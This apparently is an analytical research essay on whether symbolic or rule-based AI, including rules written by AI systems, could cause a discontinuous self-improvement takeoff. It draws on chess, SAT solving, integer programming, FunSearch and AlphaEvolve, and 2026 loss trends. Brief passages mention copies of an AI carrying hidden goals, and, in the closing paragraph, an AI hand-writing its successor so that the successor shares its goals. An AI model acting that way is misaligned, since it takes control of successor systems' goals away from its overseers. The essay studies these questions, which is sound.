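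According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, Stockfish 8, released in 2016, would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 special chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. In the same experiments, modern chess algorithms were at most slightly more than ten years ahead of the older ones. So even if somebody in the 1990s had thought of every idea in Stockfish 8 at once, the result would barely have counted as a substantial discontinuity.

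In recent chess programming, the clearest advance from a single insight came from replacing rules with a learned component. Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. For years it calculated these scores from chess concepts that experts had written into the code. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network to do the scoring instead. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports gains of 93 and 89 Elo points in two tests against the old method.

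At 50 points a year, a gain of 90 points equals 1.8 years of progress. This may be too high, because tests between versions of the same program exaggerate the difference. The 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish were 631 points apart in Stockfish's own tests, but only 379 apart on a list that included other programs. Reducing the 90-point gain by the same ratio leaves about 54 points, or roughly one year of progress.

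*Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* attributes most of that version's improvement to the network. Version 12 came out in September 2020, about eight months after version 11. A gain of 130 points would take 2.6 years at the usual rate, so the discontinuity was about two years. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes Stockfish's documentation, says that the hand-written scoring was about 250 points weaker when the developers deleted it in August 2023. If nobody had improved the hand-written scoring in the meantime, the network's lead had grown by 160 points in three years, which is close to the usual rate.

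The network idea spread to chess from shogi, a related Japanese game. Chess programs also helped somewhat in building their successors, since the developers trained the network on the programs' evaluations of millions of positions. But people had to design the network and decide what to do with the results.

Measuring small improvements also took many games. One of the two tests used 60,000 and still had a margin of error of about 2 points either way. A program that improved itself by a point or two at a time would need at least that many games to distinguish each improvement from luck.

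### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for a way to make a set of logical conditions all true, or shows that none exists. In the early 1990s, the main complete solvers used a method called DPLL. A DPLL solver guesses whether a statement is true, works out what follows, and reverses its latest guess if it reaches a contradiction.

Suppose a problem includes these four conditions:

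- not a, or not c, or d
- not a, or not c, or not d
- not a, or c, or d
- not a, or c, or not d

If a is true, then c can't be true or false, because either value would make d both true and false. So a must be false. But suppose the solver guesses that a is true and then guesses the values of 20 unrelated statements before it gets to c. When it finds the contradiction, it changes its latest unrelated guess and finds the same contradiction again. It could go through 2^20, or about a million, combinations of these guesses before it reconsiders a.

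GRASP, a solver from 1996, instead traced each contradiction to the guesses that caused it. In this example, such a solver learns "not a, or not c" from the first contradiction and "not a" from the second, so it almost immediately rules out a. This is called conflict-driven clause learning. In 2001, the solver Chaff made the method work on much larger problems by avoiding rechecking most conditions after each guess and by concentrating on statements involved in recent contradictions.

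*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* reports that these methods solved some problems from checking hardware and software designs up to a hundred times as fast as any other approach. To convert this gain into years of progress, we need the earlier rate of improvement, which nobody measured well. A hundredfold gain would equal 6.6 years of progress if solvers had been doubling in speed every year, or 13.3 years if they had been doubling every two years. Subtracting the five years between GRASP and Chaff leaves a discontinuity of about two to eight years.

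The jumps were much larger on some individual problems. In figures Grace reproduces from João Marques-Silva, one of GRASP's creators, one problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speed-up of about 16,000 times, or 14 doublings. That is a discontinuity of 12 years if speed had been doubling every year, and 26 years if it had been doubling every two. But Marques-Silva chose the problems to show how fast solvers had improved, and it isn't clear what computers the tests used. No solver tested up to 2008 could solve another problem in the collection, c6288.

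Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared the effects of better algorithms and better machines. They ran old and new solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019, and gave each solver 15 minutes per problem. They also included solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without special programming tricks. Out of 200 problems, the solvers managed:

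| Solver | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Knuth's DPLL solver | 6 | 4 |
| The same, with preprocessing | 4 | 45 |
| Knuth's clause-learning solver | 31 | 98 |
| Three solvers from 1996–2003, on average | 53 | 80 |
| Three solvers from 2016–2019, on average | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one, by 94 problems to 80. But the two groups tie at 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* cites this experiment as showing that algorithmic progress "dominates", which is too strong a claim for a result this close.

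With Knuth's solvers, twenty years of better hardware did not help plain DPLL solve more problems, but tripled the number that clause learning could solve. Clause learning made later hardware improvements more valuable. Preprocessing, which simplifies the conditions before the search begins, could also do this, and it raised the number of problems plain DPLL solved from 4 to 45.

Clause learning also took time to spread. Only 4 of the 19 solvers in the 2002 SAT competition used it, six years after GRASP, and many of the entries crashed. Progress then continued unevenly. Grace found that, on problems that appeared in successive competitions, solving times fell by 13 per cent a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36 per cent a year from 2009 to 2011. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) tested later solvers on identical hardware. The best ones hardly improved between 2016 and 2018, but made large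 gains in 2019 and 2020. There is no sign that each spurt made the next come sooner.

SAT solving did spread well beyond its original uses. Engineers and mathematicians can translate many kinds of problem, including ones in planning, chip design and combinatorics, into logical conditions. A SAT solver settled one open mathematical problem with a 200-terabyte proof. But people usually have to do the translation, and a poor one can make the problem much larger. People also have to choose which problems are worth translating, because a SAT solver can't.

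### Integer programming

An integer programming solver looks for the best plan that uses whole numbers and stays within certain limits. An airline might use one to assign planes to routes. The solver usually starts by allowing fractions, because that makes the problem much easier.

Suppose a solver has to make x + y as large as possible while keeping 2x + 2y at or below 3. With fractions allowed, the best total is 1.5. But if x and y must be whole numbers, their total must also be a whole number, so it can't exceed 1. The solver can add the limit x + y ≤ 1. This limit, called a cutting plane, excludes some fractional answers without losing any valid ones, and leaves less to search.

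The mathematician Ralph Gomory published a general method for finding cutting planes in 1958, but it took decades to become standard in commercial solvers. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a chart of solver speeds from 1990 to 2019. The largest step, labelled "Mining Theoretical Backlog", is an almost tenfold gain between two versions of a solver, when its developers added cutting planes and some supporting features.

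*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the speed of these solvers on fixed hardware doubled every 13 months for 21 years. At that rate, a tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, or 3.6 years of progress. Subtracting the time between the two versions makes the discontinuity smaller still. The earlier rate was probably slower, because the 13-month average includes the jump itself. But even if speed had been doubling only every two years, the gain would have equaled just 6.6 years of progress.

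Doubling every 13 months for 21 years multiplies speed by nearly 700,000. Cutting planes gave a tenfold jump, and many other changes produced the rest. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), no single technique explains the progress of these solvers. Since the early 2000s they have become a thousand to a million times as fast, including gains from better hardware.

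The best separate figures for algorithms and hardware come from linear programming, the easier version that allows fractions. Grace cites an estimate by Robert Bixby, who helped create two of the leading solvers, that algorithms for one type of problem had become 3,300 times as fast by 2004. Hardware had become 1,600 times as fast over the same period. Together, these roughly equal contributions meant that the problems could be solved over five million times as fast. The algorithms then improved little until 2011.

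The smooth curve for integer programming gives some support to Yudkowsky's argument, because it averages 1,892 problems of varying difficulty and so can hide sudden progress on any one of them. A problem may go unsolved for years and then be solved in seconds with one new technique. A company that needed to solve that problem would experience a sudden change.

Cutting planes partly fit the idea of a critical insight, because a well-known theory produced a large gain once somebody programmed it properly. But the gain depended on mathematics that other people had already done. The extra speed also didn't help developers find the solver's next improvement, except by letting them run tests sooner.

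### Automated proof

In 1965 the logician J. A. Robinson published the resolution rule, which may be the best example of a compact core in symbolic AI. It lets a program conclude "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". Together with a way of matching terms, this one rule can expose any contradiction in a set of statements in standard logic, given enough time. Earlier provers needed a collection of rules.

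The resolution rule didn't tell a program which statements to combine. A thousand statements form about 500,000 pairs, and each conclusion forms more. Researchers therefore spent decades adding restrictions and heuristics. There was no standard set of test problems in 1965, so nobody can say how many years of progress the rule was worth.

Resolution did eventually help with another advance, clause learning. In the SAT example, applying resolution to the first two conditions gives "not a, or not c", which is what the clause-learning solver learns from its first contradiction. Clause learning is partly a way of deciding which resolution steps are worth taking. The two ideas came thirty years apart, and it was people who connected them.

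In 1933 the mathematician Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two were the familiar rules that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" don't matter. The third was:

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x

For over 60 years, mathematicians failed to settle whether every Robbins algebra is a Boolean algebra. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP proved that the answer was yes, after about eight days of computing. Such programs had not solved a famous problem before, so there is no earlier rate of progress for measuring this apparent jump in years. EQP also built on the work of Steven Winker, who had shown that proving a simpler condition would be enough. EQP proved a condition of this kind. The program was good at searching for proofs from equations, but its success did not enable it to improve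 its own methods.

### Symbolic integration

Integration, the reverse of differentiation in calculus, shows what happens when researchers find the missing idea. In 1961, James Slagle's program SAINT used heuristics to choose among methods taught to students and solved 84 of 86 test problems. But if none of its methods worked, SAINT could not determine whether the problem was impossible or it had missed a solution.

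Around 1969, Robert Risch gave a procedure that can settle this for a very wide class of functions. Consider the integral of e^(x²). By an older theorem, if this has an answer in ordinary functions, the answer must be h·e^(x²), where h is a ratio of polynomials. Differentiating it gives (h′ + 2xh)·e^(x²), so h must satisfy:

h′ + 2xh = 1

If h is a polynomial, then 2xh contains a higher power of x than anything in h′, so nothing can cancel it to leave 1. If h has a denominator that becomes zero somewhere, differentiating raises the power of the factor that causes the zero, and again nothing can cancel it. So no such h exists. For x·e^(x²), the equation becomes h′ + 2xh = x, which has the solution h = 1/2, so the integral is e^(x²)/2 plus a constant.

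Risch's idea replaced much of the trial and error with a systematic method. Yet it's hard to find a jump in any measure. SAINT had already solved 98 per cent of its student problems, which left almost no room for improvement. The ability to prove that an integral has no ordinary answer started from practically nothing. The full procedure was also difficult to program, and specialists were still working on the hard cases decades later. The procedure depends on recognising when a complicated expression equals zero, and no general method exists for doing that.

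Risch's idea had little effect outside computer algebra. Being able to integrate any function in its range does not make a program better at proving theorems, playing chess or finding another idea like Risch's. His work is therefore good evidence that a compact theory can transform one subject, but it only weakly supports the claim that such a theory could transform a program's general ability.

### What the records leave out

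All these fields have records of progress because people could measure success and cared enough to keep working. Other lines of symbolic AI have no such records. Cyc's developers never published results on standard tests, and nobody ran EURISKO on the same problems year after year. Fields that failed altogether are even less likely to appear in a history of progress.

Judging symbolic methods by their successful solvers makes them look more productive than they were on average. But those solvers come from busy fields, where progress should be smoothest by Christiano's argument, so a jump may be more likely in neglected fields, including symbolic approaches to general intelligence.

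Grace found much faster improvement on problems chosen afterwards than on those chosen in advance. In the SAT competitions, performance improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year, depending on the type of problem. On some of Marques-Silva's hand-picked examples, it improved thousands of times over in two years. Grace recommends giving more weight to competition results, although they can also mislead if programmers tune their solvers to known problems.

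*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) warns against treating linear programming as typical of algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises a wider survey, which found that only 30 to 43 per cent of algorithms had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size.

Neither the steady progress in chess nor the jump in integration shows whether a seed AI would improve steadily or in jumps. A chess program has a fixed goal and an easy way to test whether a change helps. A seed AI would have to improve at many different tasks, including judging which changes would help it later.

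### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful new evidence would be a much larger version of the time leap test. Researchers would collect old theorem provers, planners and expert-system engines, including abandoned ones, and run every version on the same computers. People who had not built the programs would choose the problems before seeing any results. Finding old programs and getting them to run becomes harder every year. Fichte and colleagues found that the source code of one leading solver from 2003 seemed to be lost, and they couldn't get another to run on a modern operating system.

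Researchers could also remove one technique at a time from a modern solver and measure how much worse it becomes. If removing clause learning erased nearly all the progress since 1996, that would suggest that single insights are important. If removing any of twenty techniques did similar damage, that would favour Hanson's view. Researchers would also have to test the techniques in combination, since Knuth's solvers show that one technique may help little without another.

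Neither test would show whether each improvement speeds up the next. To find out, developers would have to record how many hours of work each improvement took and whether they used the previous version to find it. Suppose one group of developers had the latest solver, and an equally skilled group had only a version from five years earlier. If the first group found improvements much faster, and its lead grew with each new version, symbolic progress would have the kind of feedback that a takeoff needs. The competition results show how fast the solvers became, but not how much human work each gain required.

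## Whether the answer changes when AI systems write the rules

People wrote nearly all the rules in the programs described so far, which took a lot of their time. Cyc alone took about 2,000 person-years. If AI systems can do such work in days, an approach that once needed too much labour might become practical.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this argument to Richard Sutton in a 2025 interview. He read the Bitter Lesson as a claim that hand-crafted methods can work but depend on researchers, whose numbers grow slowly, while computing power grows exponentially. Once AGI exists, he argued, researchers will be software, so doubling the number of computers will double the number of researchers. Patel asked whether it might then make sense to have millions of them build good old-fashioned AI. In *Tomas B's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Tomas B credited Patel with the question and imagined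 a world that could support "three billion philosophers writing lisp predicates".

Sutton objected that the question assumes someone has already built AGI, and that researchers who are not superhuman cannot pass on superhuman knowledge. AlphaZero had surpassed AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge. But he also called the Bitter Lesson an observation about seventy years of history, which need not hold for the next seventy. Patel was raising a possibility more than defending it. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that if language models reach AGI first, the successors they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision of learning from experience.

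### Labour that grows as fast as computing power

To illustrate how far extra labour could take rule-based AI, suppose that learned and rule-based systems both start at zero points. Learned systems gain 10 points each time computing power doubles, and rule-based systems gain 10 each time labour doubles. If computing power doubles 20 times in ten years and labour doubles once, learned systems reach 200 points and rule-based systems reach 10.

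When AI researchers join, the workforce grows from a thousand to a million. That is about ten doublings, so rule-based systems quickly rise to 110 points. This would be an enormous jump for rule-based AI, but not for AI as a whole, because learned systems still lead with 200. If labour then grows as fast as computing power, both approaches improve at the same rate and the gap stays at 90 points. Rule-based systems catch up only if the workforce grows much more than a thousandfold, or if a doubling of labour adds more points than a doubling of computing power.

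The model also leaves out the possibility of using the new labour to improve learned systems. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought this would be a better use of it, since enough AI labour to bring rule-based AI to human level would probably take learned AI well beyond that level. Another pointed out that a machine learning researcher on a million dollars a year costs about as much as 30 high-end graphics chips, while an AI researcher might need far less hardware than that. Many laborious ways of saving computing power would then become worthwhile, and hand-crafting would return as fiddly special cases within learned systems.

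### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve write programs

Language models have already written some explicit programs that people had failed to find. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, works on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. People write an evaluator, which is a program that scores results, and a short program with a gap where one function should be. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

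1. Pick a few high-scoring versions of the function from an archive.
2. Show them to a language model, which writes a new version.
3. Run the new version and score it with the evaluator.
4. Add it to the archive if it works.

The archive is divided into separate groups of programs. FunSearch regularly clears out the worst groups and restarts them with programs from the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early. In one test problem, the goal was to find as many points as possible in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest set previously known had 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a program that built one with 512.

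AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor, can edit whole programs and optimize for several scores at once. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for a method from 1969. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also lists improvements to the circuits of production chips among AlphaEvolve's results.

Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It reported that AlphaEvolve made a routine used in training Gemini, Google's main language model, 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

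The job-assignment rule is a good example of symbolic AI written by an AI system. It is a short piece of code, and one of its advantages over a neural network is that engineers can read it, debug it and predict what it will do. The evaluator and the archive are also explicit, but the suggestions come from a learned system, which EURISKO lacked.

### The evaluator as the limit

AlphaEvolve can improve only what its evaluator can score. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, observe that AI has made discoveries fastest where results can be checked automatically and with little effort, as in code, mathematics and algorithm design. In these fields, someone has already defined what counts as success.

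In other cases, the standard may be clear but slow to apply. An evaluator for the houseplant adviser would have to wait perhaps three weeks to see whether a plant recovered. A thousand such tests, run one after another, would take about 58 years, unless thousands of owners agreed to take part at once.

Cao and Yang think the deeper problem is judging new concepts, whose value may appear only after people have used them for something else. They say that a new concept is worth having, for a given family of problems, if it meets two conditions. The first concerns length:

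length of the definition + length of all solutions with the concept < length of all solutions without it

Suppose 40 of the adviser's rules repeat the same 30-word test for too little light, for a total of 1,200 words. Defining the test once and replacing it in each rule with a two-word name would cut the total to 110 words, 30 for the definition and 80 for the names.

The second condition is that some problems become solvable for the first time. Suppose a program can try two million candidate solutions and has ten instructions to build them from. It can try every candidate up to six instructions long, but it can't try all of the billion candidates that are nine instructions long. If four of the instructions in a nine-instruction solution form a useful unit, and the program gives that unit a name, it can use the name as an eleventh instruction, and the solution becomes six instructions long.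 There are now about 1.8 million candidates of that length, so the program will find it.

This is probably the clearest way one symbolic idea could cause a jump, because a whole class of problems can become solvable at once. DreamCoder, a program that writes other programs, already does something like it. It solves a set of tasks, finds fragments that recur in its solutions, adds them to a library and uses the larger library on the next tasks. But people choose its tasks and supply its evaluator. Cao and Yang argue that outside such narrow settings, no current system decides for itself which new concepts are worth keeping.

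### What abundant programmers would and would not solve

The labor of writing rules by hand is now a much weaker objection than it was. Genewein and colleagues mention AI agents that translated a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, or at least 36,000 lines a day. At that rate, writing 30 million lines, one for each of Cyc's assertions, would take about two years and four months. Ten such projects at once could do it in 12 weeks. These estimates are optimistic because the agents had a working program to copy and check their version against, and no such program exists for common sense.

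The objection about missing knowledge still partly applies when AI systems write the rules. Language models can turn English into formal statements far more easily than Cyc could, but they can formalize only what they have learned. Some sceptics of a rapid takeoff argue that nobody can become good at most work without practice, and that the data to practise on don't exist for much of that work. Simulated practice helps only if somebody can judge whether the work was done well.

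More labour could make fragility worse. A hundred times as many programmers can write a hundred times as many rules, but those rules form about ten thousand times as many pairs that might interact. Testing would have to grow faster than the workforce, unless the programmers could divide the rules into modules. One participant in the LessWrong discussion was optimistic about this. He wrote that the world is very complicated, but any one task usually needs only a small and fairly simple part of it, so an AI could deal with one part at a time. This seems reasonable for routine tasks, but harder to believe for a program that has to redesign its own way of thinking, because every task depends on that way of thinking.

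In the same interview, Sutton described a related danger for an AI that sends out copies of itself to study different subjects and then merges what they learned into one mind. The new material could contain viruses or hidden goals, and could change the mind that took it in. Large teams of AI programmers would face this problem whenever they added each other's rules to a shared knowledge base.

Abundant labour does least for perception, since rules that turn pixels into objects end up as a neural network in all but name.

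### AI-written rules against learned rivals

Supporters of AI-written expert systems have mostly argued that AI could supply the labor needed to build them. In one online discussion, a supporter said that IBM's quiz program Watson took a large team of experts four years, but that a fleet of AI engineers might put a thousand years of work into such a system over a weekend. A critic asked for a hard task on which an expert system would outperform a small language model trained on the answers of a larger one, and expected special-purpose rules to fail on unusual cases. The supporter had no example, and replied that some loss of performance was acceptable in exchange for a system people could understand. That is a good argument for safety, but in making it the supporter conceded that rules might not perform as well.

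Programs do better as world models, which predict the results of actions. WorldCoder, an agent from 2024, has a language model write its world model in Python and correct the code when the program's predictions are wrong. In simple grid worlds, it learned from less experience than deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. This supports the view that explicit rules are most useful where data are scarce.

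In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model turn the rules of ten games, four of which they had invented, into Python programs. A conventional search program then used these programs to look ahead and choose moves. In nine of the ten games, it did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when choosing moves directly. The result shows that a learned system can be better at writing the rules of a world than at acting in it. But games have complete rules that fit on a few pages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was not a specialist player like AlphaZero.

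### Whether coding agents are already symbolic

Gary Marcus argues in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that symbolic AI has already returned. His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Leaked source code showed that it contained a central component of 3,167 lines, much of it one large "if-then" structure with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. Marcus thinks the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised this structure instantly. He calls both Claude Code and AlphaEvolve neurosymbolic, meaning that they combine neural networks with explicit symbols. He thinks Claude Code works better because of this combination, not because of scale.

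Nearly all ordinary software also contains "if-then" structures, including payroll programs that nobody calls AI. One of Marcus's readers noted that developers had surrounded language models with simple rules for years, for example to catch forbidden words in GPT-3's output. Rules alone therefore don't explain why coding agents suddenly became so useful. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives nearly the opposite account in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In this account, the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from a simpler and less interpretable process, which is training a network to predict a very large body of data.

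The best way to tell how much the explicit code and the model each contribute is to change one and keep the other fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its code around an unchanged model, and its score more than doubled. So Marcus is right that the explicit part can matter a great deal. But a language model wrote those changes, and the same code would achieve very little without a model to run. Claude Code's rules are also a poor example of readable AI. Marcus himself calls the symbolic part a mess, and its nested conditions probably resemble those in XCON.

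### Where the feedback runs

AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, cut Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent. This is a real self-improvement loop that passes through explicit code, but it was very weak. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a 1 per cent saving equals a little over three days of progress. The routine that AlphaEvolve sped up can have taken only about 5 per cent of the total training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would have equalled only about two and a half weeks of progress.

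By late 2026 AI systems were contributing far more to AI research than this. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks recent evidence makes the first stage look much stronger. Extra labour had already roughly doubled the speed of research, and a shortage of computing power had not held it back, though one might later.

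The strengths of the three stages multiply. Suppose that 1 per cent more capability yields 2 per cent more labour, that each 1 per cent of labour yields 0.5 per cent more effort, and that each 1 per cent of effort yields 0.8 per cent more capability:

r = 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8

Each gain is then four-fifths of the one before, so the gains shrink toward zero. If the middle figure rises to 0.7, r becomes 1.12 and each gain is larger than the last.

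Learned systems provide the capability in this loop. They write a lot of explicit code, and some of it improves them, but the learned systems still have to come up with the next improvement. In a takeoff of rule-based AI, the rules themselves would have to do that research. A language model could now do the judging that Lenat did for EURISKO, but the loop would then depend on a learned system.

### The acceleration of 2026

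The clearest recent acceleration has been in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Researchers measure success by the loss, or log-perplexity. If a model gives the correct next pieces of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki published OpenAI's record in November 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next piece of text rose from 37 to 40 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would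 be about 50 per cent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, using 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.117, which would take 5.3 years at the old rate, so they put progress about four and a half years ahead of the old trend. The change of trend is striking, but the lead is well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity, and it came over several models instead of in one step.

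Its causes may be fairly ordinary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of human research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A slow period like that makes later progress look faster. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

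Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

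Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models broke its trend in 2026, while two capability indices did not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

But those indices had sped up earlier, and again a change in training seems to be the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures. Models that reason at length before answering made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still updated), argues that OpenAI got this boost in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If so, some of the speed-up that people attribute to AI help with research may instead come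 from a second company adopting the same training method.

These explanations differ on how much AI contributed to its own progress, but all of them concern the training of neural networks. Explicit code may well have helped, as it did with Gemini, but the data contain no evidence that a rule-based system caused the acceleration.

### What a symbolic jump would have to show

To be evidence of a discontinuous takeoff, a rule-based system written by AI would have to beat the best AI of any kind, because beating earlier rule-based systems would be easy and would prove little. It would also have to do so across many kinds of work, because an advantage on one task is not a takeoff. Newton's laws, for example, predict the motion of the planets better than a neural network does.

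The required jump is very large because learned systems are improving so quickly. To be ten years ahead of an exponential trend after one year, a new system has to make eleven years of progress at once. If algorithms normally cut the necessary computing power by a factor of three a year, it needs a cut of:

3¹¹ ≈ 177,000

So the rule-based system would have to match last year's best learned system with about one part in 177,000 of the computing power. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold progress a year, which would make it about one part in 360 million. They attribute most past gains to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. A fair comparison would include the computing power that AI systems used to write and test the rules. Otherwise the rule-based system could look efficient even if learned systems had used an enormous amount of computing power to build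 it.

To find out whether the rules could sustain a takeoff, researchers would have to remove the language model after it had written them. If the rule-based system could then write a better version of itself, and that version could do the same, the rules alone would be sustaining the feedback loop. If progress stopped, the rules would be a useful product of learned AI, like Google's job-assignment rule.

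A switch to symbolic AI might also happen without a jump in capability. One participant in the LessWrong discussion mentioned the idea that an AI might prefer to write its successor by hand instead of training it, to be sure the successor shared its goals. The AI might accept a less capable successor for that assurance, and progress could slow for a while.
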